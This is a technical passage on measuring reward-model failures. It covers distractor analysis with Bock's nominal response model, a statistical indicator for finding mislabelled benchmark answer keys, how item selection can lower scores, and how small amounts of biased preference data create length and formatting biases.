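As ability increases, accuracy rises from 7% to 42% and then falls to 36%, because weak models choose the popular distractor and very strong ones choose the subtle distractor, as the individual curves show. Martinková and colleagues write the same statistical model in terms of the ability at which a distractor and the reference answer are equally likely. Here the reference answer becomes more likely than the popular distractor above θ = 1, and less likely than the subtle distractor above θ = 2.

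Knowing which answer a test taker picked also makes the estimate of ability more precise. Fisher information measures this precision, and its inverse is roughly the variance of the best possible estimate. In Bock's model, the information from one item is the variance of the slopes a across its answers, with each answer weighted by its probability. For the item above, the information is 0.32 at θ = 0, compared with 0.13 from right-or-wrong scoring. At θ = 1.5 the gap is much larger, 0.34 against 0.01, because accuracy is near its peak there and barely changes with ability.

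Bock fitted the model to a large sample of answers to 20 vocabulary items. Taking into account which wrong answers people picked made the ability estimates substantially more precise for people below the median but made little difference above it, probably because more able people made fewer errors.

The model needs a lot of data. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, fitted it to a physics test with 47 items and 361 answer options, without specifying which options were correct. The correct answer had the highest a in every item. The order of the wrong answers was much less stable, although each of the two main datasets had more than 9,000 sets of responses. On seven items, the most common wrong answer had the highest a among the wrong answers in one dataset and the lowest, or tied for the lowest, in the other.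 Smith and colleagues suspect that rarely chosen answers cause this instability, because a few students can greatly change the estimates for those answers.

One cited guideline is to have ten test takers per parameter, and each answer has two parameters. Under that guideline, the 1,763 four-answer items of RewardBench 2 would require about 141,000 reward models as test takers.

### A version for language models

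A language model can provide more information per item than a single pick, which reduces this problem. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probability that each of 189 language models gave to every answer letter (A, B, C and so on) immediately after reading the question, without reasoning first. The items, 31,554 in total, came from 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. These probabilities show near misses that the pick alone would hide, such as when a model gives the reference answer 40% and one distractor 38%.

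Probabilities of this kind reflect several habits besides ability, so Fei and colleagues gave each language model extra parameters. The first two change the strength of each answer:

u_k = s (a_k θ + c_k + δ_k)

Sharpness, s, describes how concentrated a model's probabilities are. Two models can rank the answers identically while one assigns its top answer a probability of 90% and the other 40%. The position preference, δ_k, describes how much the model favours the answer in position k, regardless of what that answer is.

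The third habit is fallback guessing. When an item is too hard for a model, its choice may depend less on the content and more on a default pattern, ρ_k, such as choosing C. A weight G between 0 and 1 rises as the item becomes harder relative to the model's ability, and the final probabilities come from

P(k) = exp((1 − G) u_k + G ρ_k) / Σ exp((1 − G) u_j + G ρ_j)

With s = 1, δ and ρ at zero and G = 0, this is Bock's model again.

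Fei and colleagues tested the methods by hiding some of the responses and predicting which answer each model had favoured. They also compared the ability estimates for 48 of the models with scores based on human votes on Arena. The second column gives the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical.

| Method | Hidden picks predicted correctly | Rank correlation with Arena |
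|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | – | 0.866 |
| Four-parameter right-or-wrong curve | 64.3% | 0.885 |
| Bock's model, picks only | 67.0% | 0.831 |
| Bock's model, full probabilities | 65.7% | 0.766 |
| Fei and colleagues' model | 70.7% | 0.920 |

Bock's original model was better than the right-or-wrong curve at predicting which answers the language models picked, but worse than raw accuracy at ranking those models. Wrong answers therefore carry information about more than ability, and a model with only one trait mixes that information into its ability estimate, θ. Fitting a one-trait model to reward models could likewise mix a length bias into θ.

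On average, knowing which distractor a model chose added 101% to the Fisher information per item, about as much as doubling the number of items. The main result is the size of this gain, since a positive gain on all 14 benchmarks was expected given that a negative one is mathematically impossible.

Fei and colleagues also estimated the ability of held-out language models from their wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from full responses, compared with 0.979 when they used only whether each answer was right or wrong. If errors were random guesses, the choice of distractor would be unrelated to ability. However, these rankings all come from the same fitted model, so the correlations don't show how well any of them would match an outside measure of ability.

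They define an informative distractor as a wrong answer that is the single most likely response at some level of ability, a definition that would suit reward models well. In one science item whose correct answer is "the Sun", for example, models with partial knowledge tend to pick "Saturn". On many recent benchmarks, the average item has more than one such distractor.

### Applying the model to reward models

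A scalar reward model gives four scores per item instead of four probabilities, but the same kind of formula converts one into the other:

p_k = exp(r_k) / Σ exp(r_j)

Scores of 1 for the reference answer and 2, 0 and −1 for the distractors become probabilities of 24%, 64%, 9% and 3%. With only two answers, the conversion is the Bradley-Terry formula. The general conversion comes from the economist Daniel McFadden's work on consumer choice. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds a reward model on it and adds the option of rejecting every answer. The probabilities express the size of the gaps between the reward model's scores, and don't mean that it would choose differently on another run.

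A scalar reward model scores each answer alone, so the answers have no positions, and both δ and the fallback pattern ρ, which is a preference among positions, become unnecessary. A reward model might still fall back on something else, such as length, when it can't judge quality, but a term for that would have to depend on measured features of the answers. Modeling language-model judges that see all four answers at once still requires both parameters.

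Sharpness has to stay, because reward models use different scales. Doubling all four scores in the example would raise the leading distractor from 64% to 86% without changing the order. With sharpness as the only extra parameter, the model takes a simple form:

r_k − (mean of the four scores) = s (a_k θ + c_k)

A researcher could fit this directly to the scores. Its weakness is that it uses a single value of s for each reward model, although a reward model may well produce larger gaps on safety prompts than on code.

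No published study appears to have applied Bock's model, or even a classical distractor table, to reward models. Fei and colleagues describe their work as the first application of Bock's model to language models, and none of their benchmarks concerns preferences between chatbot answers. Land and Bikel used only whether each response was right. The necessary scores are easy to produce, since Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models on RewardBench 2. That is far fewer test takers than the guideline Smith and colleagues cite, but full distributions reduce the number needed. Fei and colleagues obtained useful item parameters from as few as five language models.

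A developer with only one reward model can instead look at its errors across many items. "Distractor 2" on one item has nothing in common with "distractor 2" on the next, so the developer first has to label the distractors by a feature, such as which of the three is longest. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets 92 of the 160 precise instruction following items in RewardBench 2 wrong. If length made no difference, the model would pick the longest distractor in about 31 of those errors, and 39 or more would be significant at the 5% level. A significant result would not show whether the cause was length itself or something that tends to accompany it.

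### What to do with pairs

Most of the benchmarks on which reward models score below chance use pairs. With a single distractor, every error falls on it, so its identity adds nothing to the fact that the response was wrong. Bock's model shows this directly. For two answers it becomes

P(reference answer) = σ((a₁ − a₂)θ + (c₁ − c₂))

which is the two-parameter curve from item response theory. The additional Fisher information is exactly zero.

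One remedy is to compare distractors across items by measuring how the two answers in each pair differ in length, formatting or tone, and then checking whether accuracy falls as the difference grows. This works on any existing benchmark, but these features tend to occur together, as they do in LLMBar, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The other remedy is to change one feature of a distractor and leave the rest alone, as RM-Bench does with its three styles. Its existing scores can be regrouped into four-answer items without new runs. Each item would contain a concise correct answer and the three versions of the wrong one, so the distractors would share an error and differ mainly in style. An even split of errors across the three versions would mean that style made no difference. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM almost always scored a concise correct chat answer below a detailed wrong one, so nearly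 all of its errors on such items would probably fall on the two longer versions.

### Which features set the distractors in RewardBench 2 apart

To compare distractors by their features, a researcher must choose which features to measure. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this choice in *UNMASK*. Their program shows unlabelled examples to a language model, which proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short Python test, such as whether an answer has more than 300 words. It then runs every test on the data and keeps the patterns significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a second part, after correcting for the number of patterns tried.

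Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search separately on each domain of RewardBench 2. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that an answer with the pattern is on the stated side, divided by the same odds for an answer without the pattern.

| Domain | Significant patterns | Example | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Distractors | 6.4 |
| Focus | | More than three bullet points | Distractors | 6.1 |
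| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words | Reference answers | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Reference answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Reference answers | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Distractors | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | – | – | – |

The odds ratios can make a pattern look more decisive than it is. In the focus domain, 82% of answers with more than 300 words are distractors, but 75% of all answers are distractors, because three of the four answers to each item are wrong. The odds ratio is large mostly because only about 42% of the shorter answers are distractors. Some patterns also arise by accident from the topics of the questions. In the Ties domain, for example, answers that name a Hogwarts house are more likely to be correct.

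None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in precise instruction following. One would hope for this result in a domain where the same language model wrote all four answers to each prompt, but the search could also have missed features that a short Python test can't express.

These results describe the test items. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run a reward model on them, so the results don't show that the search "recovers known reward-model biases", as they claim. In the focus domain, the association runs against the usual bias towards length. Long answers are mostly wrong, so a reward model that favoured length would do badly, yet Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets nearly all of these items right. In the safety domain, by contrast, a reward model that simply rewarded apologies would get many items right without judging whether a refusal was appropriate.

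Ravuru and Srivastava's main experiment shows why the distinction matters. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found ten patterns associated with the labels in the training data. They then edited the patterns out of examples while preserving the meaning, and measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model detectably used the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, though only 27 edited examples were available for testing it.

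The Python tests can be reused to check whether the distractors a reward model picks have a pattern more often than those it doesn't pick. The focus domain has the richest set of patterns for this but few errors to analyze. Skywork's model gets only about 19 of the domain's 495 items wrong.

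## When the answer key or the choice of items is at fault

A reward model that ranks a distractor first may be right, because benchmarks sometimes mark the worse answer as the reference. Benchmark builders can also select items in a way that lowers scores. Before blaming a low score on the reward model, a tester has to work out how much of it these two problems could explain.

### Finding wrong keys from the responses

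If a key is correct, abler models should agree with it more often than weaker ones do. If it is wrong, they should agree with it less often. Land and Bikel based their mislabel indicator on this difference. They keep the ability estimates from their item response theory fit and fit each item's curve two more times, once with the ceiling d, its limit for very able models, forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. The item's other three parameters stay free. The indicator is

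Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve, averaged over the models. A positive value means that a curve falling to zero explains the responses better than one rising to 1.

Suppose equal numbers of weak, average and able models (θ = −1, 0 and 1) pick the reference answer 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. A curve with d = 0 can match these percentages exactly, and its average log-likelihood is −0.543. A curve with d = 1 can't fall, so the best fit is a flat line at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.611. The indicator is the difference, 0.068. Over 114 models, this average difference per model makes the responses about 2,300 times as likely under the falling curve as under the flat line. If the percentages were 50%, 70% and 90% instead, the indicator would be −0.068.

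Ranking items by the freely estimated d is simpler but works less well. Most items have a d of almost exactly 1, so d can't be used to rank them. The free fit can also settle on a poor solution. For one mislabelled item in RewardBench 2, it gave d = 0.73, although more capable models clearly picked the reference answer less often.

### How reliable the flags are

The indicator is positive for 874 of the 19,164 fitted items. To find out how many of these have a wrong key, Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to review every item, because this was too much work for human reviewers. They gave it each item along with explanations from up to three strong models that agreed with the key and up to three that preferred the leading alternative. It labelled each item as correct, mislabelled, subjective (both answers acceptable) or unsure. Land and Bikel call the results weak reference labels.

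By these labels, 98% of the 100 items with the highest Δℓ are mislabelled, as are 95% of the top 200. Both figures leave out subjective items. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% are mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there are far more unflagged items, so that 3% comes to about 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. The indicator therefore misses roughly four in ten of the items that GPT-5.4 labels mislabelled or subjective.

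Most of the information comes from the strongest models. Counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the reference answer gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, while counting rejections by all models gave 73.5%. With a smaller panel of 57 models, the indicator's precision in the top 100 was still 97%, but it dropped to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

GPT-5.4 isn't an independent referee, because it is a strong model reading other strong models' arguments, and the indicator flags items on which strong models reject the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but that doesn't rule out a bias that all strong models share. Land and Bikel also read every item with an indicator above 0.05, except for GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld bad keys. One prompt asked for at least ten palindromes of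 five letters or more. The reference answer had seven valid ones and the leading distractor had eight, but GPT-5.4 upheld the key, apparently because it relied on models that had miscounted.

The share of flagged items varies widely between subsets.

| Subset | Fitted items | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat, Hard | 349 | 112 | 32% |
| RM-Bench, chat, Normal | 326 | 44 | 13% |
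| RM-Bench, chat, Easy | 292 | 43 | 15% |
| RM-Bench, code, Hard | 576 | 69 | 12% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics, Hard | 1,385 | 35 | 3% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 112 | 23 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 406 | 42 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench, harder chat items | 412 | 41 | 10% |

These are shares of flagged items, not of confirmed errors. On the multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks, the share is below 1%.

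### How keys go wrong

Many wrong keys come from using a mechanical rule instead of judging quality. In LLMBar's Neighbor subset, the distractor is an answer to a similar instruction, so the key depends on which instruction each answer was written for. In one item, the user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The reference answer advises choosing a compatible material and optimizing the temperature. The distractor, probably written for a question about warped prints, recommends glue stick, a hotter bed, slower printing and a brim around the base. Warping and detachment have similar causes, so the distractor answers the user's question better than the reference.

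Unit tests are mechanical rules too, and they can miss bugs. One RM-Bench problem asks for a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The reference solution ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which in JavaScript returns only the second count, while the distractor correctly returns both.

Benchmarks also inherit errors from their sources. JudgeBench, which tests judges on pairs of answers to difficult questions, has an item about how far a hawk's prey travels when dropped from 180 metres. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, measured along the prey's curved path. When MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, expanded the problem to ten options, the key became 198.7 metres, even though 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench copied that key, so its reference answer is 198.7 metres. The other answer in the pair, 202.7 metres, is also wrong.

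Other items have no single best answer. In one LLMBar item, the task is to write a creative slogan for an environmental organization. The reference answer is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the distractor is a more poetic line about nature's symphony. In an RM-Bench item, both responses contain the same Rust function, character for character, and differ only in the surrounding explanation. A reward model's choice on items like these reflects its preferences and doesn't show whether it can recognize a better answer.

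### Why concise references cause disputes

RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard chat comparisons use the same prompts and underlying answers and differ only in how styles are paired. The share of flagged items is 15% on Easy, 13% on Normal and 32% on Hard, so the pairing of styles must account for most of the increase on Hard.

In two thirds of the Hard comparisons, the reference answer is a short summary of a full answer. A summary can be enough for a factual question, but not when the user wants a recipe, a program or a document. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The reference answer is an instruction to implement this in Python with a two-pointer technique and contains no code, while the distractor contains a working program. The checks that Liu, Yao and colleagues describe for the chat items concern factual accuracy, and a summary can be accurate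 without doing what the user asked.

The planted error in the distractor may also be minor. In an item about opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish, the distractor calls it a soup instead of a curry but gives a complete and more authentic recipe.

Land and Bikel's fit left out the worst cases, 27 items on which every language model in the panel rejected the reference answer. The indicator therefore didn't cover these items, so they inspected them by hand. More than half came from RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons, and they judged all of those mislabelled. The prompts include requests for an escargot recipe, a podcast script and an explanation of the finite element method, and most of the reference answers are a single sentence.

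The higher rate on Hard comparisons could also arise because strong language models prefer detailed answers more than weak models do. Accuracy would then fall as ability rises, even where the concise answer is better, and the indicator would flag correct answer keys. The flags alone don't show how often this happens.

### How far wrong keys can lower a score

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer in a share a of pairs, the key is wrong in a share e, and these errors are unrelated. The model gets credit when it and the key are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is

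a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a(1 − 2e) + e

This is the earlier formula for random reversals, with wrong keys causing the reversals. If 32% of keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 68%, one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 61%, and one that guesses still scores 50%. Even a model that always picks the worse answer scores 32%, because its choices match every wrong key. As long as fewer than half of the keys are wrong, measured accuracy can't fall below e, the share of wrong keys.

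FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored 18.6% on RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons. With 32% of the keys wrong, it could not have scored below 32% if its errors were unrelated to the wrong keys. The obvious link is style. A model that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 0% on these comparisons. But where the key is wrong because the concise reference is too short to be useful, the elaborate answer is better. If that were true of all the items with wrong keys, a model that always picked the elaborate answer would choose the better answer 32% of the time, despite its score of 0%.

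The share of flagged items, e, sets an upper limit on how much of a low score wrong keys can explain. If the reward model picked the distractor on every flagged item, and the distractor was better each time, then all of the model's measured successes come from the unflagged items. Its accuracy on those items is the measured accuracy divided by 1 − e.

| Reward model and Hard comparisons | Measured accuracy | Flagged items | Highest possible accuracy on unflagged items |
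|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, chat | 18.6% | 32% | 27% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 33.9% | 32% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, code | 30.7% | 12% | 35% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 28.4% | 3% | 29% |

Wrong keys can't explain FsfairX's result, because they would have to affect 63% of the items to bring its accuracy on the rest up to 50%. They could explain Skywork's chat score, since on the most generous assumption the model does no worse than chance on the unflagged items. That score alone is therefore weak evidence of misdirection, but the model's scores on code and mathematics are strong evidence.

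The chat rows are less certain than the others because the share of bad answer keys may differ between the two versions of the data. Liu, Yao and colleagues scored these models on 183 prompts, which would give 549 Hard comparisons, while Land and Bikel's version has 360.

On LLMBar, wrong answer keys matter even less. Land and Bikel flagged between 4.0% and 6.7% of the items in its subsets. One of the AlpacaFarm reward models scored 17.9% on the Neighbor subset, and removing 6.7% of the items, all of them ones the model had got wrong, would raise its score to only 19%.

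### Keeping the items that a judge got wrong

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still produce low scores because of how its builders chose the items. LLMBar's filter kept a pair only if at most four of the eight verdicts from ChatGPT-based judges were right. Selecting pairs this way lowers those judges' scores even if their errors were purely random. The table applies the same rule to three invented judges that each give eight verdicts per pair.

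| Judge | Accuracy on all pairs | Share of pairs kept | Accuracy on kept pairs, same verdicts | Accuracy on kept pairs, new verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Has an 80% chance of being right on every pair | 80% | 6% | 47% | 80% |
| Always right on 80% of pairs, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The guessing judge scores 39% on the kept pairs, but its score returns to 50% when it judges them again, which shows that nothing misleads it. The consistent judge scores 0% both times, so its errors are real, but the 0% applies only to the fifth of the pairs that mislead it. A scalar reward model always behaves like the consistent judge, so retesting it on the same items is useless. The retest has to use new items, made in the same way but without the filter.

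A filter based on one judge lowers another judge's score only if the two share errors. LLMBar's filter didn't use the AlpacaFarm reward models, so their low scores can't come from chance variation in the filter's verdicts. The scores show that the reward models and the ChatGPT-based judges fail on many of the same pairs, but not how often such pairs would occur in ordinary use.

Which items count as hard also depends on the model used to select them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined a filter that removes the examples a given language model finds easy. On two of its four datasets, filtering with stronger models left fewer examples.

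Filtering also raises the share of wrong keys, because a judge that answers correctly will disagree with them. Suppose 2% of candidate pairs have a wrong key and the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time. If the builders keep only the pairs on which the judge disagrees with the key, about 16% of the kept pairs will have a wrong key. Something like this may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its builders rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research group FutureHouse later found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be incorrect or misleading. Another possible cause is that expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

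Zeng and colleagues guarded against this in LLMBar by checking the surviving pairs by hand, which is probably why Land and Bikel flagged so few of them.

### Keeping the votes that went against length

Arena-StyleConflict has a related problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues kept only pairs in which a user voted for the shorter answer. If longer answers are usually better, a vote for the shorter one is more likely than other votes to be a mistake.

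Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs and 25% of votes are wrong. Voters correctly choose the shorter answer in 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% of all pairs and mistakenly choose it in 0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%. If the test keeps only the pairs where voters chose the shorter answer, the key is right in 22.5/40, or 56%, of them, so a perfect reward model would score only 56%.

An error rate of 25% is plausible for votes of this kind. Two voters who each err independently 25% of the time would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. Zeng and colleagues cite similar rates of agreement between people, with 63% on MT-Bench (a test of chatbot answers) and 66% on AlpacaFarm's data. But some of that disagreement must reflect differences in taste, and Arena voters may be more or less careful than those people.

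The score of a perfect model depends heavily on both assumptions.

| Longer answer is better in | 15% of votes wrong | 25% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 85% | 75% |
| 70% of pairs | 71% | 56% |
| 80% of pairs | 59% | 43% |

In the last cell, a perfect reward model scores below chance. This happens whenever the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better exceeds the share of correct votes.

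Under the 70% and 25% assumptions, some of the low scores on Arena-StyleConflict could come entirely from how the pairs were selected. GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored 36.2%. If all of its successes fell on the 56% of pairs with a correct key, its accuracy on those pairs would be 64%. For RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 20.3%, the same calculation gives at most 36%, which is still below chance, so mistaken votes alone would not explain its score.

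A second round of voting on the 1,000 selected pairs would show how serious the problem is. If 25% of votes are wrong and the longer answer is better in 70% of all pairs, new voters would choose the shorter answer in only 53% of the selected pairs. If they chose the shorter answer in 75% or more, the keys would be much more trustworthy.

### Shared errors that look like wrong keys

The indicator relies on stronger models being more likely to agree with a correct key. This does not hold when a wrong option attracts mainly strong models. That probably explains the six GPQA Diamond questions, out of 165, that the indicator flagged even though two independent experts had answered each correctly. One is about the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The keyed answer is about 12.6, but the models that disagreed mostly chose 3.9.

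Six out of 165 is 3.6%, slightly below the 4.6% of all fitted items that the indicator flagged. Only one of the six was among the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, so false alarms of this kind are rarer at the top of the list. But this rate can't be applied to RM-Bench, whose distractors appeal to models through style rather than plausible scientific mistakes.

Strong models often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. If every judge on a panel learned to favour long answers, and the most capable judges learned this most strongly, their responses to an item with a long incorrect answer would look the same as their responses to an item with a wrong key.

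Another statistical test would not help distinguish a bad item from one that misleads strong models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for bad items with the Rasch model, under which responses to any two items should be positively correlated, so an item that correlates negatively with others is suspect. But a distractor that misleads strong models also produces negative correlations, because the models that get other items right get this one wrong.

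Distinguishing a wrong answer key from an error the panel shares requires evidence from outside the panel. For some items, anyone can get that evidence by calculating the length of the prey's path or running the JavaScript function. For an answer that is concise but possibly too short, the only outside evidence is the judgment of people who would use it. Land and Bikel therefore describe their flagged items as a queue for review, not as a list of corrections.

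### A reward model that agrees with the wrong keys

Wrong keys can also raise a score. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the reference answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It showed no such tendency on the multiple-choice questions. If the same 40-point gap held for the flagged third of RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons, it would add about 13 points to the model's score there.

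Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The training data may have included benchmark items by accident, because the developers used 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which draw on many of the same sources as the benchmarks. Or the developers may have tuned the model to the benchmarks, for example by using benchmark scores to choose the training data or the final version. The developers' own paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reports scores on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which is normal practice and doesn't show that the scores influenced the training.

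A model can also agree with bad answer keys because it follows the same rule as the people or models that made them. GPT-4 chose the reference answers for some of RewardBench's harder chat items, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) warns that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Similarly, a reward model that puts factual accuracy above everything else would prefer RM-Bench's one-sentence summaries to useful answers with a small mistake, so it would agree with many disputed keys without having seen them.

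A smaller model from the same series, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored only 31.5% on RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons. This is some evidence against the idea that the whole series memorized the benchmark, although a smaller model would also memorize less. Skywork published the training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for this one, so outsiders can't check whether the newer data contains the flagged items.

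## Length and formatting

If the answer key is right and a reward model still prefers the distractor, something about the distractor must be raising its score. On RM-Bench's chat items, the likely causes were detail and, to a lesser extent, Markdown. Researchers can test this with matched rewrites, which are copies of answers with only one feature changed. The reward model scores both versions of each answer, and the average difference over many answers measures the feature's effect.

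*DynaCF* (2026) adapts this to benchmark pairs. It replaces the reference answer with a version in a plainer style, leaves the distractor unchanged, and records how much the gap between the scores changes and whether the reference answer now scores below the distractor.

### Why correlations mislead

Simply checking whether longer existing answers get higher scores would not isolate the effect of length. Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question, so a reward model that responded only to quality would also tend to score them higher. Existing answers differ in many other ways too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose negative texts happen to contain more typos. In a comparison of average scores, the effect of the typos would then look like an effect of the negative tone.

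When language models rewrite text, they change more than they are told to. To show this, Reber and colleagues took film reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to 30% of the words. They then told GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

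The researchers solve this by having GPT-4o rewrite the consonant version so that it begins with a vowel again. They then compare the two rewrites, ignoring the original. Neither rewrite has typos and both score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be.

This works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and affect the score equally whether or not the answer has the target feature. These assumptions are reasonable for typos but less so for length. A language model may add explanations when it lengthens an answer and drop facts when it shortens one, and those changes don't cancel. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also tests for length bias by comparing two rewrites of the same answer that are meant to differ only in length, not content.

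Removing a feature is harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded a language model's rewrites from 1 to 10, and they averaged 9.38 for adding a feature but 7.97 for removing one. Markdown is easier to remove because the wording can stay the same. For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then delete only the markup. A program confirmed that no markup was left, and the researchers read 50 pairs to check that the content had not changed.

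### How training data create a pull

Random errors in the training labels shrink the gaps between a Bradley-Terry model's scores without reversing them. For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, randomly reversing a fifth of the labels reduces the gap from log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to 0.75. A still scores higher, and two equally good answers still get equal scores.

A consistent preference shifts the gap in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model what would happen if stress changed annotators' judgments. They have no measurements of such a change, but their formula applies to any consistent preference, including one for long answers. Suppose annotators would choose the longer of two answers with probability p₀ on merit alone, and a fraction f of the labels come from annotators who choose it with probability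 p₀ + δ. The longer answer then wins a share p₀ + fδ of the comparisons, and the score gap changes by

Δr = log((p₀ + fδ) / (1 − p₀ − fδ)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If the two answers are equally good (p₀ = 0.5) and a fifth of the labels are shifted 15 percentage points toward the longer answer, the longer answer wins 53% of the time and gets a bonus of about 0.12. Collecting more labels from the same annotators estimates this bonus more precisely but doesn't remove it. A reward model that has learned to associate the extra wins with length will add a similar bonus to other long answers.

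A length bonus of 0.12 makes little difference when one answer is clearly better. It leads to the wrong choice only when it exceeds the gap due to quality, meaning that the longer of two equally good answers wins more often than the better of two equally long ones. If a correct answer beats an incorrect one of the same length 80% of the time, only a very strong preference for length could reverse the order. But if the error is so subtle that the correct answer wins only 52% of the time, the quality gap is 0.08, and a bonus of 0.12 is enough. This may be why reward models do badly when a long, polished answer contains one small mistake.

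### A few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first showed how little biased data it takes to create a format preference. They selected 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed all examples containing the format under study. They then added a small number of matched pairs in which the label always favoured the formatted version, and trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version in 200 new matched pairs. The results for bold text and lists come from separate training runs.

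| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The added 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs, and adding about 100 raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which 0.7% of pairs favoured bold text and 1.4% favoured lists. A standard Bradley-Terry model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

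The loss function helps explain why so few pairs have such a large effect. The two answers in a biased pair differ only in format, so the model can reduce its loss on that pair only by rewarding the format. Because the formatted answer is always labeled as better, a larger bonus for formatting always reduces the loss further. Zhang and colleagues had also removed examples that could have counteracted this, such as pairs in which a plain answer beat a formatted one. In a dataset with many such examples, 500 biased pairs would probably have less effect.

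Even without biased pairs, the model preferred bold text in 57.5% of the tests, about two standard errors above 50%. Part of the preference for bold text may therefore come from the base model. Reward models trained on random labels also rank answers partly by length, and that tendency seems to come from the base model too.

In ordinary preference data, the preferred answers also tend to be longer. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, they averaged 192 words and the others 160. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of this difference must reflect better content, but we can't tell how much from the labels alone.

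### Which formats reward models favour

Zhang and colleagues also ran the matched-pair test on existing models. They took answers that contained a format, removed it, and measured how often each model preferred the original, counting ties as half. With 200 pairs per format, a rate between about 43% and 57% is consistent with no preference.

| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
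|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (as a judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every format, but the three reward models each favoured some and penalized others. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that its developers fine-tuned to reduce several biases, though not format bias in particular. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

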